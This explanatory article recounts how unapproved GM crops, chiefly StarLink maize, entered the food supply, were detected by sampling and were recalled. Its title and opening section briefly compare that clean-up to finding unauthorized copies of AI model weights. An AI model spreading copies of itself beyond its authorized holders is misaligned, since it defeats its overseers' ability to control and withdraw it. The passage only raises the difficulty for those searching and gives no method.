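# Unapproved genetically modified crops in the food trade, and what they teach about unauthorized AI copies

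## How a modified crop is approved, grown, mixed and traded

A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA has been altered directly in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene that lets the plant poison the insects that eat it or survive a weedkiller. More than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States is genetically modified, according to US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and industry figures cited in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even so, countries that regulate these crops forbid each new one until an authority approves it.

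StarLink maize, Bt10 maize and LL601 rice turned up in food or feed between 2000 and 2006 without clearance for the markets they reached. US agencies found no evidence that any of them harmed people or animals, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), but some of the cases still led to recalls and lost exports. These cases also show what it takes to find and withdraw something that has already multiplied and mixed with lawful goods. An AI model is a file of numbers that whoever holds it can run, so anyone searching for unauthorized copies would face at least partly the same problem.

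### What an approval covers

Developers insert new DNA into plant cells with a disarmed bacterium or by shooting in particles coated with the DNA. These older methods do not let them choose where in the genome it lands. They then grow a whole plant from one cell that took up the DNA, and breed from that plant. Regulators call the insertion at that particular place in the genome an event, and they use the same name for every plant descended from the original.

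If the developer repeats the procedure with the same gene, the result is a different event. The protein may be identical, but the DNA is now in a different place in the genome, where it may have broken a native gene or may be more active than before. This is why European assessors begin with the insertion. Naegeli, Birch and colleagues (2017) treat the molecular description of an event as the first step in detecting unintended effects in *Guidance for the risk assessment of the presence at low level*.

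Regulators therefore approve each event separately, even when two are very similar. In March 2026 USDA published a request from the seed company Pioneer to clear DP51291, a maize that makes the same three proteins as DP23211, an older Pioneer maize that USDA had already cleared. USDA still had to compare the two, publish a draft finding, which was favourable, and invite comment, according to the National Law Review's *APHIS Seeks Public Comment on Petition to Deregulate Corn Variety* (2026). In the European Union each event has its own code. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 65/2004* (2004) sets the format: two or three characters for the applicant, five or six for the event, and a check digit that catches typing errors.

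Under this rule, Bt10 and LL601 were unapproved crops even though US agencies soon declared the traces safe. GAO noted in 2008 that both were very similar to material the agencies had already reviewed and cleared. The term "unapproved crop" covers any modified crop in a market or use for which no authority has cleared it, including one that is lawful in another country.

### Who approves what

Three American agencies share the work, under a policy of 1986 that relies on older statutes instead of a law written for biotechnology.

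USDA decides whether a modified crop may be grown without restriction, and it considers only whether the plant could injure or infect other plants. Until it decides, the developer may grow the crop only in field trials, under a permit or a lighter procedure called notification, and must keep it apart from other plants. To have these restrictions lifted, the developer files a petition. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that if USDA finds the crop is not a plant pest, it must grant "nonregulated status" and then has no power under the plant-protection statute to keep regulating it. The department authorized more than 13,000 field trials from 1987 through 2007 and had approved 73 petitions by July 2008, by GAO's count. Several trials may concern one event, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they give an idea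 of how much uncleared material has been grown in American fields.

The long-standing petition route is open again after an interruption. A USDA rule of 2020 exempted some crops from review. A federal court threw out that rule on 2 December 2024, and the department began taking petitions again on 3 March 2025, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from APHIS, the USDA branch in charge. A planned replacement would exempt, among other things, plants that another agency already regulates as pesticides. It had not appeared by 3 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026). Petitions are still arriving. Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026) describes one that APHIS announced on 9 November 2026.

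The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gets involved when a plant makes its own pesticide. It registers the pesticidal protein for sale and use, and separately either limits how much of the protein food may contain or decides that no limit is necessary. In 1998 it gave StarLink a split approval, which allowed animal feed and industrial uses but not human food. A crop that only survives a weedkiller, such as LL601 rice, makes no pesticide, so EPA regulates the weedkiller and leaves the plant to the other two agencies.

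The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of most food. For modified crops, it runs a consultation that is formally voluntary. The developer sends a summary of its own safety tests, and FDA, once satisfied, replies that it has no further questions. FDA officials told GAO for the 2016 audit that they knew of no product meant for market that had skipped this step. EPA sets limits for food, but FDA has to enforce them. *The StarLink Case*, a policy paper by Taylor and Tick written after the StarLink discovery, noted that FDA then had no field staff for routine monitoring of modified crops.

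The European Union's approval procedure is mandatory. Under a 2003 regulation, adopted after the StarLink case but before Bt10 and LL601 were discovered, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk of each event, and the European Commission and the member states then decide whether to approve it. Approval to import an event as food or feed does not include permission to plant it.

Approval in one country does not carry over to another. A developer has to file a separate dossier in every country where it wants to sell seed or where the grain might end up, and each authority reviews it at its own pace. *The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops on Agricultural Sustainability* (Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues, 2016), a review that USDA's export service paid for, found widening gaps between when the big exporters (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the United States) and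 the big importers (the European Union, China, other Asian countries) approved crops. Once a developer has sold the seed, it has no control over where a farmer's grain goes. Some developers never apply abroad because they bred the crop for a home market.

### Zero tolerance

When countries approve a crop at different times, their rules on traces can turn the gap into a trade problem. Grain buyers accept small amounts of weed seed, stones and other grains, and their contracts state how much is allowed. Most countries make no such allowance for unapproved genetically modified crops. Under this zero-tolerance policy, any detectable trace makes a shipment illegal. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization asked its 193 members about their rules, and of the only 75 that replied, 73 percent had a zero-tolerance policy (FAO 2014).

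In the trade, low-level presence means a trace of an event that the exporting country has approved and the importing country has not. FAO used a separate term, adventitious presence, for traces of an event that no country has approved after a food safety assessment, which was the status of Bt10 and LL601 when testers found them. No international agreement sets a figure for "low", and some countries interpret it as any detectable level, according to UN News' *Steady increase in incidents of genetically modified crops found in traded food*. Under that interpretation, the legal limit drops whenever laboratories become able to detect smaller traces, even if the law stays the same.

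### From seed to ship

Maize seed is normally a hybrid. The seed company keeps inbred parent lines and multiplies them in isolated fields. It then plants two lines side by side, lets one pollinate the other, and sells the resulting kernels to farmers. One kernel grows into a plant whose ear holds several hundred, so an unwanted gene in a parent line multiplies with the seed at each step. Farmers buy fresh seed every spring because the offspring of a hybrid yield less.

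Mixing starts on the farm, where the seed multiplies one last time. A combine harvester carries kernels from one field into the next, and a farmer with several varieties may put them all in one bin. The farmer then sells to an elevator, a group of silos that buys from the farms around it. Elevators sort maize by grade and moisture but not by event, and they pour one farm's delivery on top of another's. Trains and barges take the grain to mills, feed yards and ports, where it mixes with grain from other elevators. Mills grind the blend into meal for many products, and port elevators combine grain from many barges to fill one ship.

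Mixing grain from many farms is called commingling, and it keeps bulk grain cheap. Taylor and Tick observed that only the farmer knows for certain what he planted, and that he controls only his own practices and the first sale. Even residue can cause trouble further along the chain. GAO gave the example of a railcar that carries modified grain one day and unmodified grain the next. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues recount that in 2009 European ports quarantined American soybeans because the soybeans carried dust from maize that Europe had not approved.

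With rice the early steps matter more. Breeders release a new variety as a small stock of pure foundation seed. Growers plant it to produce registered seed, plant that to produce certified seed, and sell the certified seed to farmers. Suppose, for illustration, that each kilogram sown yields 80 at harvest. One kilogram of foundation seed then becomes 80 kilograms of registered seed, 6.4 tonnes of certified seed and 512 tonnes of farmers' rice. If one grain in a thousand of the foundation seed carries a stray event, and those plants yield as well as the rest, one grain in a thousand of the 512 tonnes will carry it too. Rice from different farms mixes only after that harvest, first at the dryers and storage bins, then at the mill, and again on the barges and ships that take it abroad.

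The alternative to commingling is identity preservation, which keeps one lot separate and documented from seed to buyer. It requires clean machinery, dedicated bins and often a strip of unharvested or lower-value land around the field. Farmers therefore do it when a buyer pays extra, but nobody paid extra to keep an ordinary feed maize out of the food supply.

### A small crop in large lots

Suppose an unapproved maize grows on 0.4 percent of the acreage and yields like any other maize. If each truck holds about 900 bushels and growers keep the unapproved maize in separate truckloads, one load in 250 contains it. If trucks from different farms arrive in random order, a lot made by commingling *n* loads has a 1 − 0.996^*n* chance of containing some of the unapproved maize.

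If each grower instead plants the crop on a tenth of his maize land and harvests all his maize together, 4 percent of all truckloads contain the crop. It makes up 10 percent of each of those loads, and the chance becomes 1 − 0.96^*n*.

| Lot | Truckloads in it | Share of lots affected, crop kept in separate loads | Share of lots affected, crop harvested with other maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
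| Railcar | 4 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Barge | 58 | 21% | 91% |
| Ship | 2,300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The total amount of unapproved maize is the same in both columns. In the first, a fifth of the barges carry it, at about 2 percent on average; in the second, nine in ten carry it, at less than half a percent. The second situation would be much better under a rule that allowed 1 percent, but it is far worse under zero tolerance because nearly every barge is illegal.

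Real deliveries are not random. A crop popular in one district goes to a few elevators, so fewer lots contain it, but those lots contain a higher share. Whether a test then finds the trace depends on how much grain the inspector samples. The second column is still realistic. According to Taylor and Tick's chronology, an executive of Aventis, StarLink's owner, said that much of the StarLink corn grew on a small section of larger farms and that farmers sometimes harvested it together with their other corn.

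### Three routes of escape

The first way a new gene can leave the field where it was planted is in pollen. Maize pollen travels on the wind, and a kernel that it fertilizes in a neighbour's field carries the new gene, even though the neighbour bought unmodified seed. Pollen is a smaller worry with rice, which mostly fertilizes itself. The gene goes no further than the harvested grain if the neighbour sells it for food or feed, but if he is growing seed, the gene will be planted in next year's fields.

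Mixing grain, the route in the table above, spreads an event widely but dilutes it, and the grain cannot reproduce once it is milled or eaten. If foundation seed includes a mislabelled bag or a few stray grains, however, the unwanted seed multiplies along with the good seed and its share does not fall. Every farmer who buys the variety then unknowingly plants the unwanted seed too. Recalling food does not solve this, because the source is still in the seed store.

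GAO listed six releases of regulated crops into food and feed supplies, or into crops meant for them, between 2000 and 2008. It attributed the StarLink release to pollen and to mixing after harvest, and the Bt10 release to misidentified seed. A maize that made a pharmaceutical protein escaped through pollen and through volunteers, plants that sprout unsown from the previous season's trial. For LL601 and a sister rice, LL604, the cause was "not determined", and for the sixth, a maize called Event 32, the investigation was still open. Because half of the known cases had no established route, the record is a poor basis for deciding where to put safeguards.

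### Two kinds of test

Modified grain looks like any other grain, so detecting it requires a chemical test. A strip test detects a protein. A worker grinds a sample, shakes it with water and dips in a paper strip, on which antibodies produce a coloured line within minutes if the protein is present. The test is quick enough to use while a truck waits at a grain elevator, but it can miss a protein that cooking has damaged, and it cannot distinguish two events that make the same protein. A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test detects DNA by repeatedly copying a chosen sequence; thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion. It needs a laboratory and takes longer, but it detects much smaller traces. If it targets the junction between inserted and native DNA, it is event-specific and can distinguish events that make the same protein.

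Third parties found four of the six releases on GAO's list, including StarLink, Bt10 and LL601. A USDA inspection found one, and the developer's own testing found the other.

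## How StarLink maize entered human food, 1997–2000

StarLink was a yellow maize that killed the European corn borer, a major maize pest, with Cry9C, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Farmers had sprayed Bt on food crops for more than 30 years, and in 1995 EPA had cleared a maize with a different Bt protein for people to eat. In April 1997 StarLink's developer, Plant Genetic Systems, asked EPA to register the new maize for both food and animal feed. EPA invited comments on the accompanying safety petition and received none.

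### Why EPA withheld food approval

Cry9C was unusually hard to break down. In laboratory tests it survived four hours in pepsin, a stomach enzyme that digests proteins, at a strongly acidic pH of 2, and it also withstood ten minutes at 90°C, according to EPA's *Bacillus Thuringiensis Subspecies tolworthi Cry9C Protein and the Genetic Material* (1998), the rule that let StarLink into animal feed. Bucchini and Goldman explain in *Starlink Corn* (2002) that the developers had deliberately made the protein tougher by swapping one amino acid so that trypsin, an intestinal enzyme, could not easily cut the active toxin into an inactive fragment.

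In a food allergy, exposure to a protein first primes the immune system, and a later exposure sets off the reaction, which can range from a mild rash to fatal shock. A protein that breaks down in cooking or in the stomach is less likely to prime the immune system. EPA therefore treated Cry9C's stability as a reason for concern, although stability alone does not make a protein an allergen.

No test could establish whether Cry9C would cause food allergies in people. The company could show that the protein was not an acute poison, since none of ten animals died after swallowing at least 3,760 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that its amino-acid sequence resembled no known allergen. But a new protein can cause allergy without resembling a known allergen, and EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) notes that there was no established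 animal test for food allergy in humans. Blood tests require blood from people who are already allergic. When plant breeders put a Brazil-nut protein into soybeans, researchers tested it on blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts and saw a reaction, so the breeders dropped the project. No comparable blood was available for Cry9C because nobody had a history of eating it.

The company tried again for food approval in November 1998 and sent more studies the following year. In one, blood from people allergic to maize reacted no more strongly to StarLink than to ordinary maize, but those people had not been exposed to Cry9C either. In another, Cry9C did cause allergic reactions in a strain of rat, though nobody knew how well reactions in that strain predict allergies in people. The company also submitted letters from workers who had handled StarLink and reported no allergic reactions. EPA's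 scientific advisers gave the letters no weight, because about 30 percent of any random group should report some allergy. When the advisers met in February 2000, they found no evidence that Cry9C was or was not an allergen.

US food law requires the applicant to show "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Because the question was still open, EPA could not approve StarLink for food.

### A licence that depended on farmers

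Feed was easier to approve because EPA expected livestock to break down Cry9C or fail to absorb it, so people who ate the meat, milk or eggs would take in little or none. The company narrowed its request, and in May 1998 EPA registered StarLink under the split approval, for feed and industrial use only.

Three Iowa State University professors and an assistant state attorney general wrote *The StarLink Situation* (Harl, Ginder and colleagues) during the recalls of October 2000. The paper attributes the company's choice to a "gold rush" among biotechnology firms. Keeping the grain separate was certain to be cumbersome and expensive, but a firm that waited for full approval risked losing the market to competitors.

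AgrEvo took over the StarLink registration in October 1998 and then merged with Rhône-Poulenc's agricultural business to form Aventis CropScience. In its correspondence with EPA, Aventis names AgrEvo and Plant Genetic Systems as its predecessors. Bayer later acquired Aventis CropScience, though some accounts wrongly list it among the forerunners of Syngenta, the company behind Bt10 maize.

The registration required the company to have every grower sign a promise to keep the grain out of food. The grain could not be exported either. The same restrictions applied to any maize within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of a StarLink field, because StarLink pollen might have reached it. A square field of 40 acres has about 111 acres within 660 feet of its edges, and some of those acres may belong to a neighbour who has signed nothing. Aventis CropScience's *Updated safety assessment in support of the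 pesticide petition* (2000) reports that by October 2000 the company had counted 168,000 acres of maize in these buffer zones and was still interviewing growers. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, said that month that he did not believe most producers knew about the buffer rule.

Enforcement was weak. States are mainly responsible for enforcing pesticide rules on farms, but they did not routinely track shipments of particular maize varieties. Bucchini and Goldman report that the EPA accepted a plan leaving enforcement and the tracking of seed sales to the company.

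EPA did not make the company supply a test either. The agency normally wants a method for measuring a pesticide in food, so that inspectors can enforce the legal limit, but it reasoned that Cry9C needed none because feed could lawfully contain any amount. FDA had no way to detect Cry9C in food, where no amount was lawful.

In the growers' paperwork that Harl and colleagues reproduce, the tag on each seed bag covers insects and weedkillers and refers the farmer to a separate guide, but does not mention the feed restriction. At least one seller's order form allowed the customer to grow grain "for feeding or processing", and a farmer could easily take "processing" to include milling for food.

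The grower agreement spelled out the restriction, but the version that Harl and colleagues found dates from April 2000, when StarLink was entering its third season. Sellers apparently did not ask every grower to sign it. The only penalty it listed was losing the chance to plant StarLink in 2001. In October 2000, during the recalls, Aventis was still asking growers on its website to sign and return the form.

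### Where the grain went

By EPA's count, growers planted 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000. The 2000 planting was only 0.43 percent of American maize acreage, and StarLink's share never exceeded 1.5 percent in any state. Harl and colleagues give 340,908 acres for 2000, but that number comes from a map of seed orders on Aventis's website. EPA's figure is close to the 350,000 acres Aventis reported to the agency and is the better one to use.

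Sources differ on the number of varieties. Taylor and Tick put it at 33 hybrids from 15 seed companies in January 2000, while the National Corn Growers Association listed 29 from 11 companies. One company, Garst, sold nearly all the seed, according to *The Gene Food Segregation Fantasy*. On either count, the feed-only rule had to pass from the developer through other companies to reach farmers.

Seed sellers apparently focused on districts with many livestock, where farmers could easily sell the grain as feed. Iowa alone had about 135,000 acres of StarLink, with the heaviest planting in the northwest. Some of the grain still entered general trade. John Wichtrich, the Aventis executive in charge of the response, estimated in October 2000 that 88 percent of that year's crop was still on farms or had gone to feed, but that another 9 million bushels had already left the farms. He said some growers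 had never known about the restriction or had forgotten it, and some had harvested their small plots of StarLink together with their other maize.

Elevator managers had no reason to suspect these deliveries. In August 1999, some large processors had asked farmers to identify varieties that Europe had not approved, including StarLink, but evidently not every farmer did. Just before the 2000 harvest, farmers moved a lot of stored 1999 maize into the elevators, and Harl and colleagues think it likely that some of it contained StarLink. By mid-October 2000, some grain traders estimated that 267 elevators had received StarLink.

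Mixing then diluted the StarLink grain. Aventis assumed at least seven handling and processing steps, each diluting the grain threefold, for a total of about 2,000-fold. The company cited this as reassurance that nobody would eat much Cry9C, but the same mixing also spread traces of it further.

Pollen probably accounted for less of the total. Aventis cited a study in which modified maize pollinated 1 percent of ordinary maize 100 feet downwind but only 0.03 percent at 160 feet. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), nobody could say how much StarLink had entered human food.

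### The survey of December 1999

Aventis had evidence of the leak nine months before the public did. In a survey the company commissioned in December 1999, 230 StarLink growers reported what they had done with their grain. Two had sold it for food or export. About 29 others (12.6 percent) did not know what happened to it after they sold it. Taylor and Tick take these figures from a September 2001 *New York Times* report, which drew on a government document.

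If growers like these two out of 230 had 0.9 percent of the 1999 acreage, and each acre yielded 150 bushels, they sold about 320,000 bushels, or more than 350 large truckloads. On the same assumptions, the growers who did not know where their grain went sold up to 4.7 million bushels. These estimates are rough because the first rests on only two people. The true figure may well be higher, since growers were reporting to the company whose rules they might have broken.

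The *Times* reported that the US government also had some indication of the problem more than half a year before the public discovery. If that is right, federal officials had that indication before EPA extended StarLink's registration in April 2000.

The safety assessment that Aventis CropScience sent to EPA in October 2000 is hard to reconcile with the survey. The company's consultants wrote that the grain had escaped "through means not well known" and that they had no specific data on where the 1999 crop had gone. They assumed that 13 percent had reached food, roughly the proportion of all American maize that did, because a grower who ignored the instructions would probably sell StarLink like any other maize.

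### The taco shells

In July 2000 a coalition of environmental and food-safety groups called Genetically Engineered Food Alert began a campaign to get modified ingredients off grocery shelves until companies had fully tested and labelled them. It commissioned a private laboratory, Genetic ID, to test food from supermarkets. The laboratory found StarLink DNA in Taco Bell taco shells from a shop in the Washington area. Kraft sold the shells under the restaurant chain's name.

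The *Washington Post* published the result on 18 September 2000. Some government officials were sceptical, and a biotechnology trade group questioned whether the laboratory was reliable. Aventis executives later said they had not believed the reports at first, according to *The Gene Food Segregation Fantasy*. The FDA could not settle the argument because it had no test of its own and had to develop one in a hurry with Aventis's help.

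Kraft ordered its own tests rather than wait for FDA, and they also found StarLink. On 22 September, four days after the article, it recalled every box of the shells, more than a million in all, from supermarkets across the country. The recall did not affect Taco Bell's restaurants, which bought their shells from a different supplier.

The laboratories had found StarLink's DNA, which EPA considered harmless. The possible allergen was the protein Cry9C, and Aventis found none when it tested taco shells. Millers soak maize for tortillas in a strongly alkaline solution for up to 20 hours, and Aventis expected this to break the protein down. EPA's advisers were less sure, and in July 2001 they warned that the company's method might underestimate the protein in processed food. The recalls did not depend on finding the protein, because the DNA was enough to show that a manufacturer had used maize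 that was illegal in food.

Sabritas, a PepsiCo subsidiary, made the shells for Kraft in Mexicali, Mexico, using maize from Azteca Milling's mill in Plainview, Texas. Azteca said it bought only from farmers under contract to grow varieties on its approved list, and that the list included no modified maize.

StarLink had therefore reached a mill that was already trying to keep modified maize out. Pollen from a neighbour's field might have reached a contract farmer's crop, someone might have mixed in other grain, or the seed itself might have been contaminated. In November 2000 Garst announced that a hybrid it had produced in 1998, and had not sold as StarLink, appeared to contain a small percentage of Cry9C. A farmer who planted that seed could have followed Azteca's list and still delivered maize containing the protein.

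The late discovery also limited what a recall could achieve. Most of the StarLink in American food came from the 1999 crop, and mills had already processed much of that grain by September 2000.

### From one brand to about 300 products

On 26 September Aventis told seed distributors to stop selling StarLink for the next season, and three days later it agreed with USDA to buy back the crop. On 12 October, under pressure from EPA, it gave up the registration. EPA said it had no evidence of allergic reactions to StarLink and thought any risk was extremely low. But EPA also said Aventis had been responsible for keeping the maize in animal feed, and "that responsibility clearly was not met". Allergy complaints came in after the news coverage, but government investigators later found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them.

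On 11 October, Safeway became the next big retailer to withdraw taco shells. Accounts differ on whether the shells contained StarLink. According to Taylor and Tick's chronology, which relies on press reports, a test by the campaign coalition had found StarLink in them. In a statement on 12 October, which Harl and colleagues reprint in full, EPA praised Safeway for acting quickly but described its shells only as "suspected" of containing StarLink.

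Mission Foods, a large tortilla maker, had produced the Safeway shells. It also made store-brand shells for Food Lion and Shaw's, which both chains pulled. Mission soon recalled everything it made from yellow maize and switched to white, because StarLink was a yellow variety. Mission's parent company, Gruma, also part-owned Azteca Milling, so the Kraft and Safeway shells both traced back to the same corporate group.

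Other companies also recalled products. ConAgra had withdrawn 12 cornmeal products on 4 October. Another company recalled two soups after finding the Cry9C protein itself in the dry mixes, and in late November a grain company recalled maize flakes sold to brewers. Altogether the recalls covered about 300 products.

Some companies stopped production before anyone had found StarLink in their food. Kellogg closed a plant in Michigan because its suppliers could not guarantee that their maize was free of StarLink, and ConAgra halted a mill in Kansas that it feared had received StarLink maize. Azteca stopped making yellow flour, which had been 15 to 20 percent of its output.

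FDA did not tell its field offices to collect and test foods made from yellow maize until 26 October, more than five weeks after the *Post* article. It gave the work top priority and a deadline of 15 December. Inspectors were to look for StarLink's DNA as a sign that the protein might be present.

### Finds in Japan and South Korea

The first report of StarLink overseas also came from campaigners. On 26 October American newspapers reported that a Japanese consumers' group had found it in snack foods and animal feed. Japan had not approved StarLink for any use, so both products were illegal. The same day the US government allowed exporters to ship maize with traces of StarLink, but only as feed and only to countries that had approved StarLink for that use.

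It was less clear whether StarLink was reaching Canada. The *Toronto Star* reported, also on 26 October, that it was. Canadian inspectors denied this, although Safeway's recall two weeks earlier had extended to Canada.

By mid-November South Korea had recalled 32,000 pounds (about 14.5 tonnes) of tortillas that contained StarLink. USDA officials said the maize might have arrived through a third party. Japan and South Korea were the two largest foreign buyers of American maize.

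## Removing StarLink from the maize supply, 2000–2008

Most of the StarLink harvest of 2000 was still in farm bins when Aventis gave up the registration that October. Once EPA accepted the cancellation, nobody could lawfully sell StarLink seed for planting. But the agency left the feed approval in force, as EPA (2000) explained when it reviewed the company's next request. Farmers could still sell the grain to feed yards and ethanol plants, so the clean-up meant redirecting it to those buyers rather than destroying it.

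### Buying back the harvest

Under the agreement of 29 September 2000, USDA bought that year's crop at 25 cents a bushel above the market price, and Aventis repaid the department. In January 2001 Aventis also signed contracts with 17 states, promising to compensate farmers and elevators whose maize StarLink had contaminated. It ran the rest of the work through the StarLink Enhanced Stewardship Program, which it later handed to StarLink Logistics, a separate company it had set up. The programme bought maize that had tested positive for StarLink and sent it to livestock or industrial users. It redirected millions of bushels over the years, according to EPA.

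The search began in time to trace most of the 2000 StarLink crop, but too late to trace much of the 1999 crop. *Assessing Exposure to Cry9C Protein in StarLink Corn* (Petersen and Barraj, 2005), a study that StarLink Logistics paid for, estimates that 4.8 million bushels of the 2000 crop were untraced. If the yield was 150 bushels an acre, farmers harvested about 53 million bushels of StarLink that year, so Aventis and USDA accounted for roughly nine-tenths of it. The untraced part of the 1999 crop was 17.6 million bushels, nearly half of the harvest at the same yield.

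These figures are hard to compare with the October 2000 estimate by John Wichtrich of Aventis that 9 million bushels had already left the farms. He counted 88 percent of the maize as on farms or fed to animals. If the 9 million bushels were the other 12 percent, his total was 75 million bushels, which is too much for the StarLink fields alone but about right for the fields and their buffer zones together.

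Ordinary consumption removed much of the untraced grain. EPA estimated that 13.4 percent of a year's maize is still in storage when the next year begins. Petersen and Barraj applied that fraction to the untraced StarLink and calculated that, of 7.2 million bushels in the system in 2000, just under 1 million remained in 2001 and about 300 bushels in 2005. Their calculation makes no allowance for testing and assumes that people and animals ate all the StarLink that disappeared.

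### How many kernels to test

The buy-back worked only for grain known to be StarLink, and finding the rest required tests. In November 2000 American and Japanese officials agreed on a protocol for testing food maize bound for Japan, and USDA's grain inspectors began offering official StarLink tests to exporters the same month. In December USDA published a general procedure. FDA then advised mills that grind maize dry or cook it for tortillas to test every incoming shipment of yellow maize and divert any lot that tested positive to animal feed or industrial use. The advice was not binding, and it left out wet mills, which make syrup, oil and starch, because wet milling removes nearly all the protein.

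The procedure called for at least 2,400 kernels from each truck, railcar or barge. Workers divided them into three subsamples of 800, ground each subsample and tested it with a strip. If any strip was positive, the whole lot failed.

The subsamples had to be small because the strip could not detect very low concentrations of Cry9C. StarLink kernels contained about 14,000 parts per billion (ppb) of the protein, so grinding one with 799 ordinary kernels gave about 18 ppb, which officials rounded to 20. This was close to the lowest concentration the strip could detect. If workers had ground all 2,400 kernels together, one StarLink kernel would have given only 6 ppb, and the strip could have missed it.

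The more kernels the procedure tests, the smaller the share of StarLink it can find. If a share *p* of the lot is StarLink, a kernel picked at random has a 1 − *p* chance of not being StarLink. If the picks are independent, the chance that none of *n* kernels is StarLink is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 2,400 kernels from a lot with 0.2 percent StarLink, this is 1 − 0.998^2400, or about 99 percent. At 0.01 percent, it is 1 − 0.9999^2400, or about 21 percent.

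| StarLink share of the lot | Chance of detection, 800 kernels | Chance of detection, 2,400 kernels | Kernels needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 460 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 99% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 55% | 91% | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 21% | 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 460,000 |

In its guidance, USDA claimed a 99 percent chance of detecting StarLink in any lot that contained more than 0.19 percent, and the formula confirms this. Detecting a tenth of a given share with equal certainty requires testing ten times as many kernels, so a mill that wanted to be 99 percent sure of catching 0.01 percent would have needed 58 test strips for every truck.

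If one of a ship's 2,300 truckloads of maize were pure StarLink, the cargo would be about 0.04 percent StarLink. Even if the StarLink were evenly mixed through the hold, a single test of 2,400 kernels would miss it about one time in three. The law allowed no StarLink in food, but in practice the sampling plan set a limit of around 0.2 percent. Testing the same grain again at the elevator, the port and the mill improved the odds of detecting StarLink.

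Aventis and its successor supplied the test strips and reimbursed sites for testing, but only if they reported their results. More than 400 mills, elevators and other sites took part, reporting about 70,000 tests a month by 2005. In April and August 2001, about 9.5 percent of the grain they tested was positive, and the positive rate in USDA's own tests peaked at about 14 percent that year. StarLink had been planted on less than half a percent of the country's maize acreage, but commingling had spread it across a much larger share of lots. The positive rate rose each summer, when elevators cleared out old stock before the new harvest.

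### StarLink in other companies' seed

All this testing relied on the supply of StarLink running out, which would not have happened if farmers had kept planting it by accident. In November 2000 Garst had reported finding Cry9C in one of its ordinary hybrids, and when the rest of the industry checked its stocks, at least 78 seed companies found the protein. In 2001 USDA began buying and destroying contaminated seed.

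Seed needed a stricter standard than grain because any StarLink kernel in it would multiply. A standard bag holds about 80,000 kernels. At 0.01 percent contamination, eight of them are StarLink, and a test of 2,400 kernels would find none of them four times out of five.

Seed companies told the EPA that they were testing their breeding lines, but the agency never had access to the results. The EPA concluded that the seed was nearly or entirely clean because positive tests in grain kept falling. That decline was reasonable evidence against widespread contamination, but it could not rule out a few stray plants, because routine grain tests were poor at detecting such small amounts.

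### The request for a legal limit

While mills were learning to use the strips, Aventis tried to make the remaining traces legal. On 25 October 2000 it asked EPA to permit Cry9C in food for four years, long enough for the crops of 1998 to 2000 to pass through the food supply. It later proposed a limit of 20 ppb, about the lowest level the strips could detect, which would have legalized roughly the amounts that routine testing missed.

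The company argued that Cry9C was not an allergen and that, even if it was, people were eating too little of it to become allergic or to react. It had tested blood from people allergic to common foods, and none of it reacted to Cry9C. It also pointed out that known allergens make up 1 to 54 percent of the protein in the foods that contain them, whereas Cry9C made up about 0.013 percent of the protein in StarLink. The comparison did not persuade EPA, because nobody knew whether Cry9C would behave like those allergens.

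New digestion tests were also inconclusive. In stronger acid than Aventis had used before, at a pH of 1.2 or 1.5, Cry9C seemed to last for at least 30 minutes and then disappear. Aventis concluded that little of the protein would reach the intestine intact. EPA replied that the pH of a fasting stomach ranges from below 1 to 3, a hundredfold difference in acidity, and that food may take 15 minutes or four hours to pass through. The protein might therefore pass through some people's stomachs intact.

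Members of the public cited opposing evidence from a study in which farm workers exposed to Bt sprays developed signs of sensitivity. EPA had doubts about this evidence too, because the material in the sprays differed fundamentally from Cry9C.

EPA's scientific advisers met on 28 November 2000 and found a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen, based on the properties of the protein. That rating took no account of how much Cry9C people ate. Considering the amounts in the American diet, the advisers found a low probability that people would develop allergies to it.

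EPA estimated that 99.9 percent of Americans consumed less than 57 micrograms of Cry9C a day. Aventis's estimates were about seven times lower, mainly because the company assumed that StarLink had mixed with more ordinary grain. The advisers considered EPA's method defensible but thought the result too high. Even so, 57 micrograms was not obviously too small to matter, because in people already allergic to foods such as peanut or milk, the smallest doses known to cause a reaction are between 10 and 100 micrograms of the food's protein in a meal.

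### The allergy investigation

After the taco shell recall, FDA began receiving reports of reactions, and CDC opened an investigation in November 2000 at FDA's request. CDC identified 28 people whose symptoms looked like an allergic reaction, and 17 of them provided blood. FDA's laboratory found no antibodies to Cry9C that would explain the reactions, and in June 2001 CDC reported that it had no evidence linking the illnesses to the protein.

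Critics objected that 17 people were too few. If one in ten of the people who complained had been allergic to Cry9C, all 17 samples would still have come back negative about one time in six. The laboratory also could not check that its method would detect a Cry9C allergy, because nobody had a confirmed one. EPA's advisers agreed with the government scientists that the investigation was inconclusive.

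The advisers met again in July 2001. Aventis had by then measured Cry9C in cooked foods and lowered its estimate of intake to 0.39 micrograms a day for the 99th percentile of consumers. The advisers thought the true figure might be several times higher, and noted that there was no estimate for infants who ate a lot of maize. The request failed because nobody knew how little of a food protein could set off a reaction in a very sensitive person, so the advisers could not name any amount of Cry9C that was safe.

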